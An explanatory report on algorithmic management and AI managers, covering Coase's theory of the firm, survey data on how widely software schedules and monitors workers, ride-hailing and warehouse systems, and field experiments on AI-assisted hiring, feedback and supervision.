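# AI Systems as Managers, and Whether AI-Run Firms Could Dominate Industries

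## What does a manager do, and which parts can be handed to a machine?

Management is the work of deciding what other people should do and seeing that they do it. Software now does part of this work. Apps send drivers to passengers, scanners direct warehouse workers to shelves, and scheduling programs draw up shop rosters. Researchers call this algorithmic management, meaning software that carries out or supports managerial tasks such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. More recently, AI agents have begun to run small businesses and supervise the people in them. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, databases and payments. One that decides what other workers should do and judges the results is an AI manager. A firm in which AI makes most managerial decisions is an AI-run firm, whether or not people work in it.

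Some writers expect AI managers to coordinate work far better than people can, because they can read more, copy themselves and share what they know. These writers also expect AI-run firms to outcompete other firms. Whether they are right depends on how well machines perform as managers on the evidence so far, whether they are better than people at coordination (making separate pieces of work fit together), and whether any such advantage would be large enough to let AI-run firms take over whole industries.

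### The tasks of management

Textbooks have divided the manager's job in much the same way for a century. Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer, proposed five functions in 1916: planning, staffing, commanding, coordinating and controlling. *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2022) still uses his list to sort what software does. A finer division makes it easier to see what a machine could take over. The manager of a shop gathers information, such as last week's sales and who is ill. She sets goals, and allocates work and money to reach them. She instructs her staff, monitors what they do and evaluates how well they do it. She rewards some of them and occasionally dismisses one. She settles disputes between workers, or between a worker and a customer. She also bears responsibility when something goes wrong,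 such as when the till is short or a shelf falls on somebody.

Baiocco and colleagues argue that an algorithm can support or partly carry out a managerial function if someone can encode the problem in numbers more or less unambiguously. Monitoring is easier to encode than goal-setting, since a courier's phone already records his location and delivery time. An algorithm can also predict Saturday's demand or plot a route. But Eurofound's *Platform work* (May 2025), a dossier from the EU agency that studies working conditions, held that strategic planning takes vision and creative thinking and so resists full automation, though within a year an AI agent was choosing the stock for a shop in San Francisco.

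The law also limits which parts of a manager's job a machine can take over. Under the EU's directive on platform work, a human has to take part in deactivating a worker's account, even if software could do it well alone. Responsibility is even harder to hand over, because a program owns nothing with which to pay damages, so a person or company has to be liable for its decisions.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) coined the term "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines*, a study of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. They interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers and read 128 posts from drivers' online forums. They argued that three features of the apps corresponded to roles that human managers play. A matching algorithm made decisions by offering each ride to a nearby driver, who had 15 seconds to accept. A map supplied information by shading districts according to current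 price, which drew drivers towards places where demand was high. Passengers' star ratings and the share of offers a driver accepted served as the evaluation, and a driver who scored badly could lose access to the app. These tools allowed a few managers in each city to oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. The definition also covers the "surrounding institutional devices" that support the algorithms, which is useful because a star rating has force only if the company has a policy of acting on it.

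### Four degrees of delegation

How a firm decides who works on Saturday shows how much of the manager's job it has handed to a machine. Scheduling work is a common use of the technology, and it heads the list of fifteen uses in the OECD's survey of employers.

In the mildest case, software advises a manager, who then decides. Percolata, a scheduling system that around 40 retailers have reportedly used, predicts a shop's demand from past sales, weather forecasts, public holidays and sensors that track customers through the door. It also ranks staff by their sales and identifies when and with whom they sell most, to find the best mix of people for every 15-minute slot. It can draw up the whole roster by itself, but *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021), a review of case studies, reports that store managers often take the forecast and write the roster by hand.

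Some companies go further and let software direct the workers, while people handle exceptions. The food-delivery platforms Deliveroo and Foodora ran their German operations this way. Riders booked their own shifts instead of having a manager assign them. The software sorted riders into three groups by their record, and the groups booked in turn. At Deliveroo the best-ranked riders could book from 11 a.m. on Monday, the next group from 1 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m., when the good shifts might be gone. Foodora based 30 per cent of a rider's score on weekend shifts after 8 p.m., so a rider who wanted first pick of next week's shifts had a strong reason to work on Saturday night without being told to. Both companies still employed dispatchers, who watched riders and orders in real time and helped when something went wrong.

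Some software of this kind follows fixed rules written by a programmer, such as sending a request to a worker who is within a mile of the client. Some relies on a model that has learned patterns from data to predict, for instance, how likely a worker is to finish on time. Eurofound points out that a person who reads the code can usually trace a fixed rule to its result, whereas even the developers may struggle to explain what a learned model has done. The difference may matter little to the worker, who sees neither the rules nor the model. Baiocco and colleagues add that a worker may be unable to tell whether a decision came from an algorithm or a human boss.

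An AI manager starts from a goal and has to work out the steps. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of it. Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026), but failed to schedule anyone for the opening on the first weekend and had to get one of them to come in at the last minute, SFist (2026) reported. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg's account, Luna instead scheduled too few people for the weekend peak and changed the roster after discussing it with the team. An ordinary scheduling program would probably not have left the opening unstaffed, but it could not have persuaded an employee to come in.

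Andon Labs has kept some of the manager's tasks. It is the workers' legal employer, guarantees their pay and can step in when needed. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company decide what the worker gets. In the dismissal covered by The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (August 2026), Luna made the recommendation, and people reviewed it and carried it out.

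Some of the boldest predictions about AI in business concern fully automated firms, which have no human workers and so no Saturday shift to fill. A fully automated translation firm would only have to decide how many copies of an AI model to run that day and how much computing to pay for. A shop is harder to automate fully because somebody has to unpack the boxes, and Luna hires people for the physical tasks it cannot do. A shop without employees would need robots for those tasks or would have to buy the work from another firm, whose employees might still work in the shop on Saturday.

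Wood proposed another scale, with six levels adapted from the classification of self-driving cars, ranging from no automation to a system that human managers cannot overrule. Baiocco and colleagues reduced these to four in 2022. They argued that even the most automated platforms needed people to design the algorithms, maintain them and deal with unforeseen cases, so full automation was "purely theoretical". They thought planning was the hardest function to automate because it means setting strategies and rules, which algorithms could not do on their own. Luna has already weakened this last point by choosing the shop's merchandise and writing an attendance policy, although it later lost track of the policy. Their wider point about full automation still holds for Andon Market, where people continue to intervene.

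### Why firms exist, and why they are hard to run

Prices coordinate an economy without anyone in charge. When demand for something rises, its price goes up and people produce more of it. Inside a firm, managers direct the work instead. Coase (1937) observed in *The Nature of the Firm* that a worker moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. If prices coordinate so well, it is puzzling that firms exist and pay managers to do it.

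Coase's answer was that using the market has costs. For each purchase, a buyer has to find out the going price, negotiate, and conclude a contract. *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991), his Nobel lecture, adds the costs of inspecting what was bought and settling disputes over it. A shop could hire its Saturday staff by auction each Saturday morning, but the negotiations would take up the morning. Instead it signs one contract with each worker, who agrees to follow directions within certain limits in return for a wage. The contract deliberately leaves the details open, because nobody knows in January how busy a Saturday in June will be. The manager fills them in later with a roster.

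Ride-hailing platforms steer drivers partly by price, through a map of high-demand districts, and partly by ratings and rules that look much like supervision. European courts have had to decide whether this makes the platforms employers. In Eurofound's reading of the rulings, matching workers with clients is compatible with self-employment, while giving instructions, monitoring and imposing sanctions point towards an employer.

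Organising work inside a firm also has costs. Coase asked why, if it had none, one big firm would not produce everything. As a firm grows, each extra activity tends to cost more to organise, and its managers make more mistakes in allocating staff and money. Economists call this diminishing returns to management. The problem is worse when the firm's activities are farther apart or more varied. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm. Suppose that, on top of the cleaner's wage, arranging weekend cleaning through an outside company costs a shop $20 in time and trouble, while supervising its own cleaner would cost $30. The shop will use the outside company. If better management cuts the $30 to $10, it will employ a cleaner.

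Coase concluded from this reasoning that better managerial technique makes firms larger, but he added a qualification in a footnote that matters for AI. An invention such as the telephone lowers the cost of both running a distant branch and dealing with a distant supplier, so whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further. An AI agent that can manage a department can presumably also compare suppliers and draft contracts, so cheaper management alone does not guarantee bigger firms. Larger firms also do not necessarily beat their competitors. According to Coase, a firm survives only if it coordinates its work more cheaply than either the market or another firm could.

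Much of the cost of organising comes from what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. (An "agent" here is anyone who acts on another's behalf, not specifically an AI agent.) Owners cannot see everything their managers do, and managers cannot watch all their staff. Software has not removed the problem. Uber and Lyft wanted drivers to accept whatever ride came up, but the drivers that Lee and colleagues studied had their own preferences and knew the streets. Some switched off the app's driver mode on the way back from a long trip, avoided bars so they wouldn't pick up drunk passengers, or arranged repeat rides with customers by phone. The companies used incentives to keep acceptance high, including occasional offers of guaranteed hourly pay for drivers who took enough of the rides they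 were sent.

An AI manager adds a link to this chain. It may be able to watch the staff more closely than any person could. But it also acts for an owner, who cannot follow everything it does and needs a way to check that it is pursuing the owner's goals.

The other lasting difficulty is tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and often cannot. An experienced shop manager knows which two of her staff work badly together, and can hear from the way someone agrees to a Saturday shift that he will probably not turn up. Such knowledge may be one reason managers who had Percolata kept writing rosters by hand. It is hard to use in any system that needs its problems expressed in numbers. AI agents are less restricted because they can work from ordinary language and pictures. Luna, for example, talks to its staff over the messaging service Slack and can ask them for photographs of the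 shop. But an agent still does not learn what staff cannot describe or show, or what they would rather the boss did not know.

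## How widely do algorithms already manage workers, and how do they do it?

Algorithmic management has spread far beyond the ride-hailing and delivery apps where researchers first studied it. In the summer of 2024, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed mid-level managers at about 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) analysed the answers for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. The survey covered 15 uses of software, from drawing up schedules to keeping a leaderboard of the best performers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it used software in at least one of these ways.

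### What managers report

In the United States 90 per cent of managers reported at least one tool. The figure was 81 per cent in France, 78 per cent in Germany and Spain, 76 per cent in Italy and 40 per cent in Japan. A summary of the survey, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, also gives the share of firms with each kind of tool:

| Kind of tool | Uses on the list | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
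|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Schedules, tasks, clients, instructions | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | Completed work, hours, speed, conversations, location, fatigue, health and safety | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating | Targets, rewards, sanctions, leaderboards | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

American firms also use many more tools. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76 per cent of US managers have ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often have three to five. Adoption rates don't show this difference, because a French shop with a rota program and an American call centre that scores every conversation both count as adopters.

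US firms differ most from European and Japanese firms in their use of tools that can hurt workers. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that 67 per cent of US firms use software to sanction poor performance, compared with 4 per cent in the four European countries and 1 per cent in Japan. Software that tracks the content or tone of conversations, calls and emails is used by 55 per cent of firms in the United States and 6 per cent in Europe. Stan attributes the gap to law, but the OECD's summary lists regulation as one of several possible reasons, including the attitudes of firms and workers.

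Sixty per cent of managers think the software has improved their own decisions, mainly because they have more information, decide faster and have more freedom to decide. But nearly two-thirds have at least one worry about it. The most common, at 28 per cent, is that it is unclear who is accountable when a decision turns out wrong. Another 27 per cent say they cannot follow the software's logic, and 27 per cent think it doesn't protect workers' health enough. Managers in the United States commonly believe the software reduces bias, while those in Europe and Japan more often see no effect or an increase.

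The OECD counts even programs that collect data about workers without processing it, such as electronic time clocks, so the 90 per cent figure does not measure how many firms use AI. The survey also relies on managers to judge their own decisions, and managers with more data may well feel that they are deciding better even if they are not.

The share of firms that use algorithmic management can differ from the share of workers it covers. Suppose ten firms employ 100 people each, and nine of them use a scheduling program, but only for the 30 warehouse workers at each firm. Then 90 per cent of the firms use algorithmic management, but it covers only 27 per cent of the workers.

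### What workers report

Surveys of workers give much lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed more than 70,000 workers across all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025, according to the Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025). The centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software automatically sets the schedules of 24 per cent of EU workers and allocates tasks to 21 per cent. Monitoring is more common. Employers automatically record the hours of 37 per cent of workers and film 14 per cent at work. Only 2 per cent work under strong forms of both monitoring and algorithmic management.

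The same survey found that software tends to direct some workers and grade others. Automated instructions and rosters are most common in transport, and are also common in health care and manufacturing. Automated rewards, rankings and customer ratings are most common in finance, retail, hospitality and information technology.

Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, published in October 2026, is the newest analysis, though its interviews date from 2024. Among EU employees, 19 per cent said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18 per cent that it allocated their tasks and 10 per cent that it determined their working hours. The last figure is less than half the Joint Research Centre's 24 per cent. Wording probably explains part of the difference. If a program drafts the roster and a manager approves it, workers could reasonably say that the program allocates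 their shifts but does not determine them. Eurofound's earlier *A new world of work*, based on the same interviews, reports that a program decided some element of the job for 26 per cent of all workers, just over half of whom had a clear procedure for disputing its decisions.

American workers report more algorithmic management. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) draws on a survey of 1,273 people. An automated system set schedules for 34 per cent of them at least some of the time and assigned tasks to 32 per cent, and about four in ten experienced at least one of the two. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) describes a much larger survey from early 2025, in which 42 per cent of employees said that technology monitored their performance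 at least a little and 17 per cent did not know. The share who did not know reflects a weakness of worker surveys. Many employers have no duty to disclose the software they use, so some workers are unaware of it and others suspect it where there is none.

About a fifth of EU workers and a third of American workers get tasks from software, and for many of them a human manager is still involved. The OECD's 90 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people take instructions from software.

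### Inside a ride-hailing app

Ride-hailing shows algorithmic management at its most complete, because software prices the work, assigns it, grades it and can help to end it.

When a passenger enters a destination, the Uber app quotes a fare. Under dynamic pricing, the fare depends on conditions at the time, and the driver's pay need not be a fixed share of it. Drivers cannot see the formula, so for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and Datta (2025) worked with drivers and union organisers to infer its effects from 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its share of fares rose, drivers' pay fell, and both pay and the allocation of jobs became harder to predict.

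Some critics suspect that platforms tailor pay to the individual worker. Sathuluri (2026), in *Why Gig Platform Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis*, relays the argument that a company could use a driver's acceptance rate, response times and location history to work out the lowest pay the driver would accept. The companies attribute changes in pay to demand and market conditions. Binns and colleagues found that inequality between drivers grew, which fits the suspicion. But drivers who work at different times and in different places would also earn different amounts under a formula that ignored who they were.

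Next the software has to choose a driver. In its early days Uber simply sent each passenger the closest free car, by Uber's own account. Now Uber, like its rival Lyft, collects requests into a batch and assigns them together. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* explains why with an example of two riders and two drivers. Rider 1 asks for a car, and Rider 2 asks moments later. The pick-up times are:

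| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Driver B | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

Driver B is closest to Rider 1, two minutes away, so the nearest-car rule sends B there at once. Driver A then has to travel ten minutes to Rider 2, and the two pick-ups take 12 minutes in total. If the software waits a few seconds and considers both requests together, it can send A to Rider 1 in three minutes and B to Rider 2 in five, for a total of 8 minutes. Rider 1 waits one minute longer, but Rider 2 waits five minutes less. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) points out that the nearest-car rule makes the total 50 per cent longer.

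Ten riders and ten drivers can be paired up in more than 3.6 million ways, so ride-hailing companies use mathematical methods that find the best set of pairs without trying them all. The software gives each possible pair of a rider *r* and a driver *d* a weight *w*(*r*,*d*), which is higher for better matches. It then picks the set of pairs with the largest total weight, with no rider or driver in more than one pair. Mathematicians call this maximum-weight matching. *GenMatch* (2026), a study of dispatching at the ride-hailing company DiDi, describes a deployed system that solves this problem with the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, a standard method.

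A human dispatcher who takes calls one at a time will tend to follow a rule like sending the nearest car, because she cannot compare every car with every caller every few seconds. The ability to make these comparisons gives machines a real but narrow advantage in coordination, since it depends on someone having defined a numerical score for how good a match is.

How a ride-hailing company scores each pairing of driver and rider is a management decision. A company that cares only about waiting time can use minutes as the score, but drivers may turn requests down. Lyft therefore multiplies each pair's score by the driver's predicted chance of accepting, according to *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026). Suppose one driver has a score of 10 and a 50% chance of accepting, while another has a score of 8 and a 90% chance. Their weighted scores are 5 and 7.2, so the second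 driver gets the offer. The first driver gets fewer offers because he is choosy, even though no manager decided to punish him for it.

The Jakarta Post's *Platform workers need more than algorithmic transparency* (2026) describes a platform in Indonesia that sells drivers subscriptions and gives subscribers priority when it assigns orders. Drivers who do not pay get fewer orders or less efficient ones.

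Platforms also evaluate workers after each trip. Uber and Lyft already used star ratings and acceptance rates for this when Lee and colleagues studied them in 2015, and platforms have since added data from workers' phones. Sathuluri, drawing on a Human Rights Watch investigation of seven American gig platforms, describes systems that turn speed, braking and phone use into behaviour scores. These scores can affect how often workers get offers and whether they keep their accounts. Platforms also reward workers with bonuses. Uber's "Quest" scheme pays extra for completing a series of rides, which gives drivers a reason to keep driving.

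The last step is deactivation, in which the company closes a worker's account, ending his work. A low score can lead to this without any manager looking into what caused it. Stephen Normandin had delivered parcels for Amazon in Phoenix for almost four years, with excellent ratings, when his assignments changed in 2020 to include stops before dawn at locked apartment complexes and at delivery lockers that wouldn't open. The Contrarian's *Your Boss Is a Piece of Software*, which retells a Bloomberg report, recounts that his scores fell while he spent half an hour at a time on the phone to Amazon's support line. Weeks later he received a dismissal letter that cited those scores. His manager had played no part in the decision, though a short phone call to Normandin would have revealed the problem with the locked gates.

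### Inside a warehouse

Warehouse software can assign tasks directly, because the employer doesn't have to persuade workers to accept each one. In a typical system, a customer's order for a kettle, a book and a toothbrush becomes three lines in a database, each with a shelf location. The software combines lines from several orders into one trip, arranges the stops to reduce walking, and sends them one at a time to the handheld scanner of a worker called a picker. When she scans an item at the shelf, the system confirms that it is the right one, records the time and shows her next stop.

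Employers can measure warehouse workers' speed from the same records they use to run the warehouse. Handheld scanners at Amazon, for example, track how fast workers pack and sort, according to the LPE Project's *Your Boss Is Probably Spying on You*. Dividing the number of items by the hours worked gives a pick rate, which software can compare with a target or with colleagues' rates.

Suppose the target is 120 items an hour, or one every 30 seconds. A picker who stops scanning for 12 minutes falls 24 items behind, and to meet the target she has to pick one item every 24 seconds for the rest of the hour. The scanner doesn't record whether she went to the toilet, waited for a forklift to clear the aisle or helped a new colleague find a shelf, so even useful work counts against her.

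Warehouse software can detect pauses in work by measuring the time between scans. When France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business in December 2023, it described three of the company's indicators. Two flagged pauses, one for those of ten minutes or more and the other for those between one and ten minutes. The third flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that working that fast was likely to lead to mistakes.

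A program can then compare the rate and the idle time with set limits and issue a warning when a worker crosses them. In a letter to American labour officials, which The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon described a system that generated warnings and dismissals over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override it. In 2021 the company began averaging idle time over a longer period, so that one bad hour would count for less. Both the override and the averaging are attempts to restore some of the judgement that a supervisor on the floor would have used.

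### What language models change

The systems that manage drivers and warehouse workers work with times, places and scores. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also process complaints, excuses, emails and conversations.

Call centres were early users of algorithmic management. Equitable Growth describes AI assistants that listen to calls, track their tone, emotion and content, and suggest what the worker should say next. Older software could count and time a worker's calls, but a supervisor had to listen to recordings to find out whether customers got sensible answers, and could sample only a few. A language model can review every call, although it may misjudge an accent or a joke and repeat that mistake across all of them.

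AI can also hold job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. An AI voice agent interviewed some of them and human recruiters interviewed others. In both cases, human recruiters assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire.

A manager can also give a language model a year of sales figures, customer comments, project notes and messages, and ask it to draft an employee's appraisal. This saves her hours, and the draft may include a success from months ago that she had forgotten. But the model works only from what somebody recorded, so the draft may omit an employee's help in calming a quarrel in the stockroom and give too much weight to long updates about modest achievements.

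Written explanations may also make the software seem easier to understand than it is. A driver whose rating drops to 4.6 gets no explanation, whereas a language model can write a fluent explanation of why an employee scored badly, though it may not describe what actually produced the score. Managers who could not follow the logic of older tools may find the new ones more convincing but be no better able to check them.

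Most firms still leave decisions to people. A Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized EU companies in October 2026 found that 42 per cent used AI or algorithmic management, most of them in a limited and experimental way. That figure includes AI for customer service, which was the most common use. According to the Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, companies said that only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated, and 49 per cent of companies did not trust such systems with decisions about staff.

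## Does management by algorithm raise output, and what does it do to workers?

Six in ten managers in the OECD's survey believed that algorithmic management software had improved their decisions, but their belief does not show that the software raises output. Higher output at firms that buy scheduling programs would not show it either, because those firms may also train their staff better or have more orders to fill. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who works under the software, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Researchers have run several such experiments in real workplaces. Most found gains, but one found a loss, and one of the most striking gains came from what workers believed about the software.

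### Matching and assigning work

The best-known evidence on ride-hailing is observational. *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (Cramer and Krueger, 2016) compares the share of working time that taxi drivers and drivers for UberX, Uber's largest category, spent with a paying passenger. UberX drivers had a passenger about half the time, while taxi drivers had one 32 per cent of the time in Boston and nearly half the time in New York. In Los Angeles, where taxi data covered only mileage, UberX drivers had a passenger for 64 per cent of their miles and taxi drivers for 41 per cent. Across five American cities, the share of time or miles with a passenger was on average 38 per cent higher for UberX drivers than for taxi drivers.

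The matching algorithm probably accounts for only part of the gain. Uber had more cars on the road than any taxi company in most cities, so an Uber was more likely to be nearby. Licensing rules stopped many taxis from picking up passengers outside their home area. Uber's drivers could also choose their hours, and surge pricing led more of them to work when demand was high.

A simulation of New York's taxi market by other economists gives a rough idea of what matching alone can do. They estimated that drivers would spend 9.3 per cent less time searching if they always knew where the closest passenger was. That is more than enough to explain UberX's lead in New York, which was at most about 5 per cent, but far too little to explain its 44 per cent lead in Boston. Better matching presumably helps more, though, in a city where drivers can't find passengers just by driving down the street.

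In a 2019 warehouse experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, Bing Bai and colleagues tested what happens when workers believe that software, rather than a boss, has assigned their work. They followed 50 pickers for two weeks. Half got each list of items from a manager, and the other half scanned a barcode to get theirs from a device. An algorithm had set the assignments for both groups, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, so the experiment did not compare an algorithm's assignments with a manager's. The pickers who used the device were 17.9 per cent more productive, or 15.6 per cent after the researchers adjusted for workload, time of day and differences between the workers.

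The pickers thought the software was fairer, and those who cared most about fairness gained the most. A second field experiment gave similar results. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that Bai attributes the gain to workers' belief that the algorithm is fairer, whether or not it is. A firm could presumably get the same gain from a mediocre algorithm, and lose it once workers decided the algorithm was unfair.

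*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) tested whether an algorithm could assign work better than managers. Peru's environmental enforcement agency had a backlog of cases against companies, each with a legal deadline. It built an algorithm that estimated how many days each case would take and assigned cases to analysts so that the agency would finish as many as possible. In the experiment, the algorithm assigned cases to 56 analysts and managers assigned them to another 39. The two groups handled 1,405 cases in total.

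Analysts finished 40 per cent of their cases by the end of the year when managers chose the cases, and about 35 per cent when they worked from the algorithm's lists. Fines and appeal results were similar in both groups, so the analysts whose managers chose their cases had not simply rushed.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the difference to the managers' tacit knowledge. The managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, and they had some idea who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure. The algorithm had no data on any of this, and it drew up its lists before the agency had hired 34 of the analysts who would work through them.

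The result is not certain. If the algorithm made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. The managers also had fewer analysts to consider than usual, so they may have chosen more carefully than they normally would. Finally, the experiment tested only one program, and another might do better if it had records of how each analyst had handled earlier cases.

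The agency's software did help in a more modest role, when it showed analysts a suggested completion date for some randomly chosen cases. This raised the share of those cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mainly among cases that managers had assigned.

Advice also helped at Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company. Researchers randomly gave some of nearly 6,000 shoppers AI guidance on where to find products and how to move around the store. The guidance raised their productivity by 3.16 per cent and cut refunds by 3.83 per cent, according to INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026). Newer shoppers relied on it more but did not consistently do better with it. Experienced shoppers were better at combining it with their own judgement, especially on complicated orders. One of the researchers works for Instacart's parent company,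 but the trial had more than a hundred times as many workers as Bai's, and its gain of about 3 per cent is probably a better guide to how much directions from software can raise productivity in a simple job.

Software can also account for workers' tendency to depart from instructions. Dennis Zhang, one of Bai's co-authors, helped design a packing algorithm for Alibaba's warehouses that predicts how workers will adjust its instructions. It could save the company more than $2.6 million a year, according to Washington University's Olin Blog.

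### Hiring, appraising and coaching

The largest experiment concerns hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a trial in the Philippines in which either an AI or a person interviewed applicants, and human recruiters judged the interviews. In the AI group, 9.73 per cent of applicants received a job offer, compared with 8.70 per cent in the other group, which is about one extra offer for every hundred applicants, or 12 per cent more. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month. These two figures cover all applicants, so they largely reflect the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 per cent more likely to be employed a month later.

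Although the AI's interviews led to more job offers, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the people hired, according to the latest version of their study. They attribute the AI's success to consistency. Recruiters each conduct the same interview somewhat differently, which makes applicants harder to compare. The AI kept to the same structure while adapting its questions to the answers. But its interviews were only slightly more likely to be comprehensive (42 per cent, against 39 per cent of those led by people).

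Having different people conduct and assess the interviews may also have contributed. Recruiters in the human group assessed only interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group assessed interviews they had not conducted. If this separation helps, a firm could also achieve it with two people.

AI interviews also had drawbacks. Five per cent of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7 per cent of interviews. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But when applicants could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI, and 3.3 per cent of those it interviewed reported gender discrimination, compared with 6 per cent of those interviewed by a human. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026),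 a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that Jabarian thinks AI interviewers currently suit structured roles with many applicants.

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two effects of using AI to give employees feedback on their performance. The "deployment effect" is the gain from better feedback, since software can analyse more of what an employee does. The "disclosure effect" is the harm that may follow when employees learn that the feedback came from AI. Fox School of Business' *Can AI Feedback Improve Employee Performance?* (2021) describes both effects, reporting that AI's better feedback raised productivity but that distrust of managers and a feeling of being expendable worked against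 the gain. This gives firms a reason to conceal their use of AI, though the damage to trust would presumably be greater if employees found out.

Knowing that an AI will judge the work can also change how people do it. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent. They told about half the workers that a person would judge the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. Workers told to expect the AI judge wrote more in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds for the other group. But for a given length, their captions were modestly worse, whether people or an AI did the grading. Their use of outside tools, which the researchers inferred mainly from pasted text, was nearly double that of the other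 group.

Perhaps the workers assumed that a machine would reward length, or felt less embarrassed about sending it careless work. Either way, a firm that counted only words per hour would have recorded an improvement. Grading by AI was also much cheaper. The AI graded every caption for $11.67, plus a day's work on the program, while three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

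Coaching by software has helped some workers much more than others. In one experiment with customer-support agents, AI assistance raised productivity by 15 per cent on average and by up to 30 per cent among the less experienced, while the best agents gained almost nothing. But in a telemarketing trial, the skilled agents benefited most. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests that the results differ because the support tool helped novices imitate top performers, while the telemarketing chatbot filtered out uninterested customers before they reached a person, which left weaker agents with a harder mix of calls.

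Researchers have tested day-to-day supervision far less. In an often-cited trial at Student Marketing Agency, a Canadian firm, 26 remote employees worked under a human manager, an AI manager or both. According to the BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?*, the AI got staff to plan their workdays in advance 44 per cent of the time, the human manager 45 per cent, and the two together 72 per cent. For logging in on time, the figures were 42, 44 and 46 per cent, so the pair had only a small advantage.

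These numbers are weak evidence. Each group had about nine people on average, and the company that sells the AI manager, Inspira, ran the study with academics. No group worked without a manager, so nobody can tell how much difference any of the managers made. The published accounts also disagree. In one, the AI only equals the human manager. Grensing-Pophal's *Is There Management Potential for AI?* describes what appears to be the same pilot, with 27 employees of a digital marketing firm, but gives success rates for planning of 74 per cent under the AI and 60 per cent under human supervision.

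### Autonomy, trust and stress

Experiments like these mostly measure output over days or months. The broadest evidence on how workers are affected comes from surveys. *Computer in Command* (Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard, 2024) surveyed 6,769 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, mainly in warehouses and customer service. It combined eight practices, such as automated scheduling and speed monitoring, into an index. Workers with higher scores had less autonomy and more work. They trusted their managers less and felt less trusted by them. They were also less satisfied, more stressed and more afraid of losing their jobs. The Swedish part of the survey, which covered only warehouse workers, showed the same pattern (FEPS, *Computer in command*, 2024).

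Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. Companies under pressure to cut costs may both buy more monitoring software and push their staff harder, in which case workers would be stressed even without the software. The causation could also run the other way, because the index depends on what workers believe. Among those asked whether their employer monitored their computer activity, 73 per cent were not sure, and a worker who already distrusts her boss may be quicker to assume she is being monitored. An earlier study of German and Spanish workers found only weak and mixed correlations. Jensen and colleagues think this was because few of its participants worked under much algorithmic management.

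The survey also asked how much say employees had at work and how openly managers explained their decisions. Where employees had a lot of influence, algorithmic management was no longer linked to lower autonomy, trust or job satisfaction, and openness weakened these links too. But the links with workload, stress and job insecurity remained. That makes sense if part of the strain comes from the pace of the work, which doesn't slow down when managers explain the targets.

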